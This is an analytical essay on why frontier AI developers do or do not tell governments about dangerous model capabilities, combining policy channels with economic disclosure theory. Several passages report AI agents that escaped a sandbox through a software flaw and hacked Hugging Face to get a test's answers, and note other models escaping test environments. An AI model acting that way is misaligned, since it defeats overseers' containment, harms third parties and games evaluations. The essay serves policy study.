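# Why AI developers tell governments about dangerous capabilities, or keep silent

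## What notice to government is, and what developers have promised

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test a model before anyone outside the company can use it, so they are usually the first to learn that it can help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, build a biological weapon or automate AI research. A government that wants to patch its systems in time depends on developers to tell it what they find. Very few laws require them to disclose what a model can do, and when they do tell a government, they mostly do so under voluntary commitments.

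A developer gives notice when it tells a government that a model has a dangerous capability or may soon have one. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm at scale. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which the largest developers belong, uses nearly the same idea under the name "capabilities of concern". Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* gives as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous capability at which a developer's own rules, or a law, require action.

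An incident report differs from notice of a capability because it describes harm or unauthorised action that has already occurred. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same distinction. A developer may brief an agency on a novel capability at any time, but it files an incident report after a specific event that meets set criteria, usually because the law requires it.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. The announcement caused alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). It is a well-known example of a developer disclosing a capability, though it counts as notice to government only in a loose sense because it was addressed to the public.

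*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes one incident, the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own agents were responsible. It had been testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks, and had confined them to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. The agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw and hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

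The two kinds of news overlap here, since governments also learned something about what OpenAI's models could do from its account of the breach. But they learned it after the damage, and notice is meant to reach them beforehand.

### Five choices

A developer that suspects a dangerous capability can give the government full, vague or late notice, or it can keep silent. Full notice means telling officials what the model can do, how the testers established it and how sure they are, early enough for officials to act. Vague notice is true but too general to be useful, such as a statement that a coming model is "stronger at cybersecurity". Late notice comes when customers already have the model and it is too late to prepare.

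A developer can also avoid finding out whether its model has a dangerous capability. If it never runs the test, or runs it with little elicitation (effort to draw out what the model can do), it can honestly say it has nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena point out that a badly drafted law can reward this. If a company has to report only after it has carried out a risk assessment, and no rule sets a minimum standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to do it less rigorously or skip it.

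### The channels in December 2026

| Channel | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Notification clauses in developers' safety frameworks | Capabilities | Voluntary promise |
| Testing agreements with CAISI, the US testing body | Capabilities | Voluntary |
| Testing by the UK AI Security Institute | Capabilities | Voluntary |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Capabilities, chiefly cyber | Voluntary |
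| California's SB 53 | Incidents, plus summaries of some risk assessments | Mandatory |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incidents | Mandatory from January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Incidents, plus some assessments of internal use | Mandatory |
| EU AI Act | Both, with computing power standing in for capability | Mandatory |
| EU code of practice | Both | Voluntary to sign |

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing models and for acting when one reaches a capability threshold. Some frameworks contain a notification clause, in which the developer states when it will inform a government. The developer chooses the clause's wording and what triggers it. Such a promise can carry some legal weight, because SB 53 allows California to penalise a large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework.

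Under a testing agreement, government staff examine the model themselves, so they don't have to rely on the developer's account of what it can do. In the United States, this is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Tech Jacks Solutions, a trade site, counted voluntary agreements with five developers in May 2026 and stressed that they are separate from the executive order. The center has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* notes. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and that the White House had recently asked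 the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

That counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, regularly tests leading models before release, again with the developers' consent. A developer that wants to inform both the American and British governments may have to displease one of them. *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, an article on the Greek news site enikos.gr, relayed a Politico story that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. Anthropic appears to have complied in the case of Claude Mythos 5.1. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that he had no access to that model, though his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before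 its release.

The three state laws are binding, and they mainly cover incidents. All three require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which the laws define in identical words, as Arnold and Llerena explain. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. It counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

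Even the Hugging Face breach may fall outside this definition. It is unclear whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing, and a break-in with limited financial loss and no injuries is weak evidence of catastrophic risk. A capability that testers find in an evaluation, with nobody hurt and no controls subverted, meets none of the four descriptions. When a report is due, the developer has to provide little more than the date and a short summary.

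As a partial exception, SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Such a summary could reveal a capability before anything goes wrong. Arnold and Llerena criticize some state laws for restricting agencies from sharing this material, because information of national importance might then stay with an agency in Illinois. New York's law does not apply yet. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (WXXI News, October 2026).

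The EU AI Act comes closest to a binding duty of notice, though indirectly. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model meets the Act's test for "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that a model meets it if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission therefore learns that a model is large, which is a rough guide to what it can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes such thresholds as often imperfect but necessary. Article 55 adds a duty to report serious incidents. The detail on capabilities comes through the code of practice, whose signatories promise to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models, including its risk assessment, before putting the model on the market. Developers don't have to sign, but those that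 don't must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements.

Some newer arrangements are related to these channels but add no duty to notify the government. In October 2026 NIST and two US security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation, which recommend telling the government among other steps, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The accord that leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September commits them to internal controls that track capabilities and to outside auditors. iDNES.cz, in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), reported that the companies are to hire the auditors by the end of the year and that an independent oversight committee should meet by 31 January 2027. The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information on capabilities of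 concern with one another, and the Forum says it is still exploring sharing with governments.

### The executive order and its confidential framework

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models are "covered frontier models". It also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still in development meets the designation. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. The 30 days are therefore counted back from the release to those partners,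 which may come well before the public release.

The order rules out using this section to create any mandatory licence or preclearance. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggested that participation, though voluntary, may prove close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. OpenAI said within days that it would comply, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*.

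A White House official said the framework was complete by its deadline at the start of August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune on 4 August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only companies that might take part would know the details. Some details leaked at once when people briefed on the meetings told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), that a covered model is a closed-source, state-of-the-art model that carries national security risks, and that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". On that account, the framework leaves out open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

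Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still changing. In The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, granted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works. That seems right for notice to government. Publishing the benchmark might help a developer train a model specifically to pass the test, or show an adversary what the government fears, but it is hard to see how publishing the procedure for notifying the government would do either.

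Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say whether they took part, as CBS News noted in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public therefore knows about participation mostly from what companies choose to announce. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company had submitted Astra, and called the process "productive". Before the framework existed, Forlini reported, the government had worked with OpenAI ahead of the July release of GPT-5.6, and Google said it had provided its 3.5 Flash Cyber model early. These statements cover access to models, but not what capabilities the developers described or the testers found.

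As far as the public record shows, the framework was still unpublished in early December 2026. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A first batch of 132 pages arrived within two weeks, almost wholly redacted, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 30 October the government refused to hand over the key documents, as The Information also reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a summary of the government's letter by the small outlet Bot Mutiny, puts the total at 30 records and 60 pages. One is a seven-page "Voluntary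 AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July.

The government's index of those records includes 28 messages, dated between 25 June and 17 September, telling AI developers which trusted partners could have a covered model before release. So some developers did put covered models through the process. The earliest message is dated five weeks before the framework was finished. The developers' names and what they told the government about their models are still secret.

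### When telling pays

Nearly every channel for reporting capabilities is voluntary, so a developer's decision to tell the government depends a good deal on its own interest. If it considers only the effects on itself, telling may earn it trust, some influence over the rules, help in defending against misuse and lighter penalties if something later goes wrong. Telling may also lead to restrictions or even a government takeover of the model, leak its findings to rivals and frighten its investors. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants expect regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability to follow.

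Silence also carries a risk, because somebody may find out. The expected loss from silence is what the developer would lose if it were found out, multiplied by the probability of that happening. A developer of this kind tells the government when the expected gains from telling, minus the expected losses, leave it better off than the expected loss from silence would. It may therefore tell even when it expects to lose more than it gains by telling, if discovery is likely and damaging enough. If discovery is improbable, a developer with more to lose than to gain by telling will keep quiet.

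## When silence reveals a danger and when it hides one

Withholding a test result may hurt a developer even if nobody ever finds the result. Officials know that developers test their models, so when a developer reports nothing about a new model, they may wonder why. If they conclude that the news must be bad, they can restrict the model anyway. What a developer gains from silence therefore depends on how officials interpret it.

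Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly by looking at sellers who know the quality of their goods and managers who know how their firms are doing. None of their evidence is about AI. Their models fit dangerous capabilities better than incidents, because those models are about facts that only one side can observe. An incident often has a victim who can report it, as Hugging Face did.

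### How disclosure unravels

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that could hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number, and buyers know that the seller knows. The seller can't lie, because a buyer can count the apples afterwards, but can be vague or say nothing.

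Suppose the seller says the box holds at least six apples. A buyer can work out that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and may as well state the true number.

The same reasoning applies to developers. Suppose a model's danger ranges from 0 (harmless) to 1 (the worst anyone thinks possible), with every level equally likely, and officials restrict each model in proportion to the danger they expect from it. Every developer has tested its model and knows its danger level.

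If no developer says anything, officials have to treat all the models alike, at the average danger of 0.5. The developer with the safest model then faces restrictions suited to a much more dangerous one, which it can escape by showing officials its results. Every other developer below 0.5 has the same reason to disclose. Once they have all done so, the undisclosed models lie between 0.5 and 1, so officials raise their estimate for a silent developer to 0.75. Developers between 0.5 and 0.75 then do better by disclosing, which raises the estimate to 0.875, and so on. In the end, only the developer with the most dangerous model has no reason to disclose, and it gains nothing by staying silent because officials already assume the worst about it.

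Economists call this process unravelling. A developer can think the whole sequence through beforehand and disclose at once, so it doesn't have to happen in rounds. Kevin Smith of Stanford University gives a short proof in his lecture slides (*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*), restated here in terms of danger. Suppose the process stopped early, with every developer above some cutoff level of danger staying silent. The average danger in that silent group must be higher than the cutoff, so a developer right at the cutoff would look safer if it disclosed. It would therefore disclose, and the cutoff would move up. The same is true of every cutoff below the maximum.

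*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who has several pieces of data on a product. He can report or conceal each piece but can't misreport any. A buyer who considers the salesman's motives assumes that whatever he holds back is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by telling everything.

Neither result relies on competition between sellers. Grossman chose to model a monopolist who would never deal with the same buyers again, because that seller has the most to gain by misleading them. He asked whether a law requiring sellers to disclose adds anything to a law against lying, and in his model it does not. If frontier AI met his conditions, governments would not need mandatory notice. They would only have to punish false statements and treat silence with suspicion.

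Those conditions are hard to meet. Disclosure must not disadvantage the developer, and officials must be able to check what the developer tells them. If disclosure does carry a disadvantage, for example because rivals learn from it, only developers with fairly safe models will find it worthwhile. Officials must also know that the developer has a result and draw the right conclusion when they don't receive it. Milgrom acknowledged that his version assumes, in effect, that the buyer can verify even the claim "I have reported everything I know."

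### Hiding among the untested

An official who hears nothing from a developer may not know whether it has tested its model yet. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not harm their firms' future earnings. His best-known answer is that outsiders can't be sure the managers have any such information. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. When investors can't tell whether silent managers are ignorant or withholding bad news, managers disclose only part of what they know.

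Even a very small doubt about whether a developer has a result is enough to prevent full disclosure. Suppose that every developer with a result disclosed it. Officials would then know that a silent developer had no result, and they would assume that its model was of average danger. A developer with an alarming result would therefore keep quiet to pass for average. A developer that hasn't tested its model can't prevent this, because it can't prove that it has no result.

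To calculate how many developers hide their results, we can again assume that danger is evenly spread from 0 to 1 and that restrictions are proportional to expected danger. But each developer now has a test result with probability q, regardless of how dangerous its model is. Developers with results below some cutoff t disclose them, and those with results above t stay silent, so we need to find t.

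Officials who hear nothing could be dealing with either of two groups:

- Untested developers, who make up a share 1 − q of the total. The average danger of their models is 1/2.
- Developers hiding a result above t, who make up a share q(1 − t). Their results lie between t and 1, so the average is (1 + t)/2.

To get the average danger among all silent developers, multiply each group's share by its average, add the two products and divide by the combined share:

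[(1 − q) × 1/2 + q(1 − t) × (1 + t)/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + q(1 − t)]

This simplifies to (1 − qt²) / (2(1 − qt)).

Now take a developer whose result is exactly t. If it discloses, officials restrict it in proportion to t. If it stays silent, they restrict it in proportion to the average just calculated. The cutoff is the point where the two are equal, since a developer with a safer model would rather disclose and one with a more dangerous model would rather hide. So

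t = (1 − qt²) / (2(1 − qt))

Multiplying both sides by 2(1 − qt) gives 2t − 2qt² = 1 − qt², which rearranges to

qt² − 2t + 1 = 0

The quadratic formula has two solutions, (1 + √(1 − q))/q and (1 − √(1 − q))/q. The first is greater than 1 whenever q is below 1, so it can't be a level of danger. That leaves

t = (1 − √(1 − q)) / q

Suppose three developers in four have a result, so q = 0.75. The square root of 0.25 is 0.5, and t = 0.5/0.75, or two thirds. Among the developers that have tested, the third with the most dangerous results stay silent, and they make up a quarter of all developers. Another quarter are silent because they have no result, so half of all silent developers are hiding a result.

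The table gives the same calculation for other values of q.

| Chance that a developer has a result (q) | Cutoff for disclosure (t) | Developers that stay silent | Developers hiding a result | Silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.59 | 71% | 21% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.67 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.76 | 32% | 22% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.91 | 10% | 9% | 90% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0% | 0% | none |

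When officials are certain that a developer has a result (q = 1), everyone discloses, as Grossman and Milgrom found. But even when officials are 99% sure, 9% of developers hide a result, and those are the worst results. More testing can increase hiding at first, because developers have more results to hide. In this example, the number of hidden results rises until q reaches 0.75 and then falls.

On average, the officials in this example are right about silent developers, and their restrictions add up to the same total as if they knew everything. But the restrictions fall on the wrong developers. At q = 0.75, officials treat every silent developer as if its model had a danger of 0.67. That is too harsh on the untested developers, whose models average 0.5, and far too lenient on a developer hiding a result of 0.95.

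A government could choose to treat silent developers more harshly than the evidence warrants. Suppose it announced that it would assume a danger of 0.9 for every silent developer's model. Developers with results up to 0.9 would then disclose them, and only the most dangerous tenth of results would stay hidden. But about three quarters of the developers that stayed silent would have no result to disclose, and the true average danger of the silent group would be about 0.6. The policy would get more disclosure by punishing developers that have nothing to hide. That may be acceptable if testing is cheap, since an untested developer can then escape the penalty by running the test. It is harder to justify when a small company can't afford to test well, and officials may find it hard to keep to the policy once such a company complains.

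Assuming that results are spread evenly from 0 to 1 affects the exact numbers but not the general pattern. Smith shows that this kind of model always has a single cutoff, and that developers whose results are safer than average always disclose. He also shows that changing the average or the spread doesn't change the probability of disclosure if values follow a normal distribution, or another distribution that can be shifted or stretched. So if each generation of AI models is more dangerous than the last and everyone knows it, developers don't become more likely to disclose. At q = 0.75, the worst third of results stay hidden in every generation, even as those results become more dangerous.

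The assumption that restrictions rise smoothly with danger matters more, because governments tend to use thresholds. Under the American framework, for example, a model either is or isn't a "covered frontier model". Suppose that officials restrict only models whose expected danger is above 0.8. If they think there is a 75% chance that a developer has a result (q = 0.75), the average danger of silent developers can't exceed two thirds, whichever developers choose to disclose. The cutoff in the Dye model is the one that makes silence look as bad as possible, a general result that Smith attributes to Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer. Officials who follow the 0.8 rule will therefore never act against a silent developer, and a developer with a result of 0.95 can avoid restriction by staying silent. Silence alone would raise the officials' estimate to 0.8 only if they were about 94% sure that the developer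 had a result.

### How people read silence

We have assumed so far that the listener reasons perfectly. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested in the laboratory whether people do. In the experiment's game, a sender had private information and decided whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then acted on the information or on the sender's silence. The experimenters also asked players for their beliefs, including what senders expected receivers to do, so that they could check whether a player who departed from the theory was confused about the game or was responding sensibly to the other player.

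Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so disclosure didn't unravel completely. They withheld more when they expected receivers to be more lenient, and on average their expectations were accurate. Receivers acted on their beliefs, but many of those beliefs were too generous to silent senders. This pattern appeared when players didn't get repeated feedback, which suggests that people can learn to distrust silence if they repeatedly find out what was withheld.

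The worked example shows roughly how much such leniency could matter. Suppose that every developer has a result, so that disclosure ought to unravel fully, but officials assume that silent developers' results are of average danger, 0.5. Developers with results above 0.5 then stay silent, so half of all results remain hidden, and their true average is 0.75. If officials later learn that average and adjust to it, unravelling resumes. Developers with results between 0.5 and 0.75 start to disclose, and officials' next adjustment raises their estimate to 0.875.

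When only three developers in four have results, feedback soon stops helping. Officials who start by estimating the average danger among silent developers at 0.5 discover that it is 0.65, and after one more correction their estimate is almost two thirds, where it settles. Feedback has then corrected their excessive trust in silent developers, but the most dangerous third of results are still hidden, and officials still can't tell an untested developer from one with something to hide.

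Finance researchers have studied the same weakness in investors. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* models a stock market in which prices don't fully reflect what a firm's silence implies. Investors in the model read silence too favorably, so managers are under less pressure to speak, and they disclose less. The paper tests this using managers' earnings forecasts. The mechanism is the same as in the laboratory, where senders withheld more when they expected a lenient response.

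It is uncertain how far this applies to governments. The players in the laboratory game had no professional training in suspicion, whereas security agencies employ people to look for what others are hiding. But the game was simple, and officials have a harder task. They must judge whether a result exists, how dangerous it might be and whether the developer has some innocent reason for keeping quiet. They also get little useful feedback. To learn from a silence, they must eventually find out what lay behind it, which they never do if the developer hides the result successfully. The few cases that do come to light may be unusual, such as those in which a model caused an incident.

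### Which assumptions hold for frontier AI

There are few frontier developers, but that doesn't in itself prevent unravelling, since Grossman's argument works with a single seller. The small number probably helps officials, who can follow each company closely and ask it outright whether it has tested a given model. If false answers carry a penalty, a direct question makes it much harder to hide a result by staying silent. A developer that has a result must then admit it, lie, or refuse to answer, and refusing looks much worse than not having volunteered anything. But officials also see too few cases to learn what share of silent developers are hiding something, so the percentages in the worked example would be guesses in practice.

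Whether officials know that a result exists depends a good deal on timing. Developers with safety frameworks have said publicly that they test their models, and some have given government testers access. When such a developer releases a model, officials can be nearly certain that it has results on the main dangers. Smith suggests to researchers who study firms that when managers clearly have the information, the cost of disclosing it is the more likely explanation for silence. He gives clinical trials in the drug industry as an example of where Dye's model fits, because results arrive at times that outsiders can't predict.

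A model still in development is much more like the clinical trial. Officials may not know that the model exists, let alone that training has finished, that testers have started work or which dangers they are testing for. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) warns that without better visibility, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. Notice is most valuable early, while there is still time to prepare, but officials can interpret silence most easily just before release, when it is almost too late to do much about the danger.

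Barnett recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities and protection for whistleblowers, and mentions inspectors stationed permanently at the companies as a further option. In terms of the model, inspectors would restart the unravelling just by telling officials which developers had results, even if they never saw the results. A cheaper measure with a similar effect would be to require developers to report when they begin and finish each set of tests, so that officials would know when to expect news.

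Secrecy and politics can make silence harder to interpret. Because the American framework lets companies keep their participation confidential, investors and foreign governments can't tell whether a developer that has announced nothing has skipped the review or gone through it quietly. Only the officials who run the review can draw any conclusion. British testers' lack of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 may likewise have a political explanation unrelated to how dangerous the model is, since the White House reportedly asked them to wait their turn. When silence has such explanations, a developer with a bad result can more easily stay silent without raising suspicion.

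The assumption that officials can verify what they hear is even weaker, because the results of a capability test depend on how hard the testers try to elicit the capability. If a model breaks into a protected network during a test, the testers know it can do at least that much, but a model that fails with the tools, prompts and time they gave it might have succeeded with a stronger effort.

This undermines the first step of unravelling, in which the developer with the safest model proves that its model is safe. Grossman's seller can take that step because "*at least* six apples" is good news for a buyer, and a count confirms it. A developer needs to prove that its model can do *at most* so much harm, and tests don't establish that. Officials can check that the developer ran a test and got a low score, but the score could reflect a safe model or a weak test. If officials discount low scores,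 safe developers gain less by disclosing them, and fewer may do so.

Officials can reduce this problem by running the tests themselves or by setting a minimum standard for elicitation. A low score is then stronger evidence of safety, which gives a safe developer a reason to disclose it. But officials also need to know how much risk a score implies. Barnett argues that this is hard to infer from benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare models, and that benchmarks often miss important capabilities. Unravelling requires officials to rank disclosures from safest to most dangerous. If they can't tell whether a score on one cyber test indicates more danger than a different score on another, a developer can disclose a lot without revealing how its model ranks.

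Someone has to keep track of which developer has tested what, notice when an expected report doesn't arrive and decide what that means. This takes staff, and the American testing center has a small budget. Intelligence agencies also take part in the American review, so the government as a whole can do more than that budget suggests, but the testing agreements are with the center.

In one variation in Milgrom's paper, a salesman has N pieces of data but the buyer can take in only k of them. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the k most favourable pieces. The buyer correctly infers that each of the remaining pieces is no better than the worst one reported, but can't tell how much worse they are. Similarly, a developer that has run fifty tests and briefs officials who have time for five can pick the five most reassuring without saying anything false. Officials could limit this by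 choosing the five tests themselves, if they know enough about the model to choose well.

These models predict that governments will hear about the most dangerous results last, yet Anthropic volunteered its highly unwelcome findings about Mythos Preview. Smith cites work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that models of voluntary disclosure also can't account for how often managers at ordinary firms publish forecasts of bad news. He points out that the models assume managers care only about the short-term share price. Real managers may also want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear a lawsuit if the news comes out late.

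## Benefits of telling: trust, influence over rules and help with defence

Anthropic was in open conflict with the US government when it told officials about Mythos Preview. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then labelled it a "supply chain risk", and the White House ordered federal agencies to phase out its tools, which Anthropic challenged in court. According to an Anthropic official in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026), the company still briefed senior officials on everything the model could do, in both attack and defence, before any external release. It had talked to the testing center CAISI and to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks.

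This is the company's own account, and its timing is unclear. *The Zero-Day Monster*, a newsletter article, reports that a misconfigured system at Anthropic exposed internal documents about the model in late March. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026), which mentions that many outside partners had already been using it for several weeks. If the company briefed officials before those partners got access, it probably did so before the leak. If "external release" means the April announcement, some officials may have been briefed after the model's existence was already public. Either way, the company was telling officials about a capability before anyone had reported an attack with the model.

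### Trust

After something goes wrong, officials have to decide quickly whether to believe the developer's account. If the developer has accurately reported bad news to them before, officials have some reason to trust its account and may let it fix the problem instead of stepping in. They are likely to be less patient with a developer they have caught hiding something.

Telling has immediate drawbacks for the developer, while the goodwill it earns helps only if a problem occurs later and the officials handling it know about the earlier candour. For example, if a developer sees a 40% chance of a serious incident in the next two years, and a 50% chance that the officials who then decide how to treat the developer will remember its openness, the expected value of the goodwill is 0.4 × 0.5, or a fifth of what their patience would save. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer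 might discount goodwill heavily when officials change jobs often.

Anthropic's dealings with the government in April are about the best example on record of the benefits of telling. CAISI tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model despite the order to phase out the company's tools, and three congressional committees held or requested briefings within a week, according to The News International's *Why federal agencies are secretly testing Anthropic's new 'Mythos' model*. The White House budget office told cabinet departments that it was setting up protections so that they could begin using Mythos, but it didn't promise access or give a date, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in The Indian Express' *White House to give US agencies Anthropic Mythos access*. So Anthropic kept a working relationship with parts of a government that was trying to stop using its products. Its candour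 probably helped, but the agencies also had a strong interest in the model itself.

Any goodwill Anthropic had earned with CISA and the testing center did not prevent the administration from ordering it on 12 June to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models. The company switched the models off for everyone until the end of the month. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, thought the government's conduct looked punitive and arbitrary and had left trust low (Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*).

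Written agreements may preserve goodwill better than personal relationships do. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the testing center's predecessor in 2024. Both companies kept working with the center after the president changed and the center was renamed for the first time, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. A new official can look up an agreement or a file of past reports, but somebody has to keep the file and read it, which is hard to guarantee at a center without a permanent head.

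### Influence over the rules

The first developer to explain a danger to officials also gets to suggest how to measure it and what to do about it. Officials without tests of their own are likely to start with the developer's.

Anthropic did this openly in its April announcement. Its remedy was to give selected defenders the model before anyone else. The company also promised recommendations on how to disclose software flaws and on standards for regulated industries, and invited other developers to help set standards for the whole industry. Eight weeks later, Trump's executive order set out a similar sequence, in which the government sees a model first and "trusted partners" get it next. Officials had just watched Anthropic try staged release, but no public document shows that they took the idea from the company, and it is a fairly obvious one.

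Influence over rules can also be worth money, because the same rule costs some firms more than others. A developer that already employs testers and has built safeguards pays little to comply with a law requiring them, while a rival without them has to add them or delay its model.

Both leading American developers called for binding rules in late 2026. According to Reuters, OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, seven weeks after admitting that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying its latest model by six weeks and limiting employees' use of it. He said that without better safeguards the model was more likely to be misused or to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026)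 reports that Amodei also suggested a new law could empower the federal testing center to decide when developers must pause training. These calls followed a summer in which models from several companies escaped their test environments, so they are evidence of how developers respond to incidents at least as much as to capabilities.

Such calls may have a public-spirited motive. A developer that holds back alone loses ground to rivals that don't, so one that takes the danger seriously has good reason to want a law that binds everybody. Amodei presented the delay as a way to show that responsible practices are possible and to push competitors towards them.

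A cynic would point out that Anthropic had already paid for outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to its models, and that a law tying pauses to safeguards would most burden the companies whose safeguards were weakest. The timing was also convenient, since Democrats had just won the House and their leader had promised to make AI regulation a priority. If rules were coming anyway, it made sense to support them early with a draft ready.

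Both explanations can be true at once. Egan and colleagues recount that early aviation companies asked for federal safety standards to persuade the public that flying was safe. The standards benefited both passengers and airlines.

Since both motives lead to the same speech, we have to look at other behaviour to tell them apart:

- **Costs accepted without a law.** Anthropic's delay counts for something, but outsiders can't tell how much it cost, because they don't know whether the model was otherwise ready. It would count for more if a competitor released a better model in the meantime and Anthropic still waited. Amodei said that the company might extend the delay in January if it wasn't satisfied with its progress.
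- **Positions on details.** A public-spirited developer would sometimes support a provision that hurts it more than its rivals. The three companies' comments on the draft of the confidential framework would be good evidence if anyone could read them. The framework's reported omission of open models is not what one would expect if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models are mostly closed, had written it to burden their competitors, though a voluntary framework may not be much of a burden.
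- **Attitude to state laws.** Differing state rules raise companies' compliance costs. A developer that wants a national law only as a replacement for stricter state laws is asking for less regulation.
- **Support for a strong regulator.** An independent, well-funded center could order a pause that Anthropic opposed. On its present budget, the center would have to lean on the developers' own expertise. It would therefore be informative to see whether Anthropic lobbies for the center's budget as hard as it does for its powers.

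A developer may not be able to control what officials do with its warning. Anthropic spent the spring explaining how dangerous a model like Mythos could be. In June the government restricted Anthropic's models, and the company protested that the concern didn't justify the restrictions.

### Help with defence

A developer can restrict its own model, but it can't repair a hospital's software or order a power company to fix its systems. Governments can warn the organisations at risk, check whether other models have the same capability and alert allies. They also have knowledge that a developer can't easily get. For instance, testers need classified knowledge to judge whether a model would really help someone build a nuclear weapon, and Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration on this since early 2024. Officials who know about a dangerous capability also share responsibility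 for what happens next.

Early notice is useful even if the developer doesn't release its model, because other developers usually catch up. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the government that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If they were right, the danger officials heard about already extended beyond one company.

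Anthropic tried to use that time through Project Glasswing. It gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free usage so they could search their own code for flaws before attackers did.

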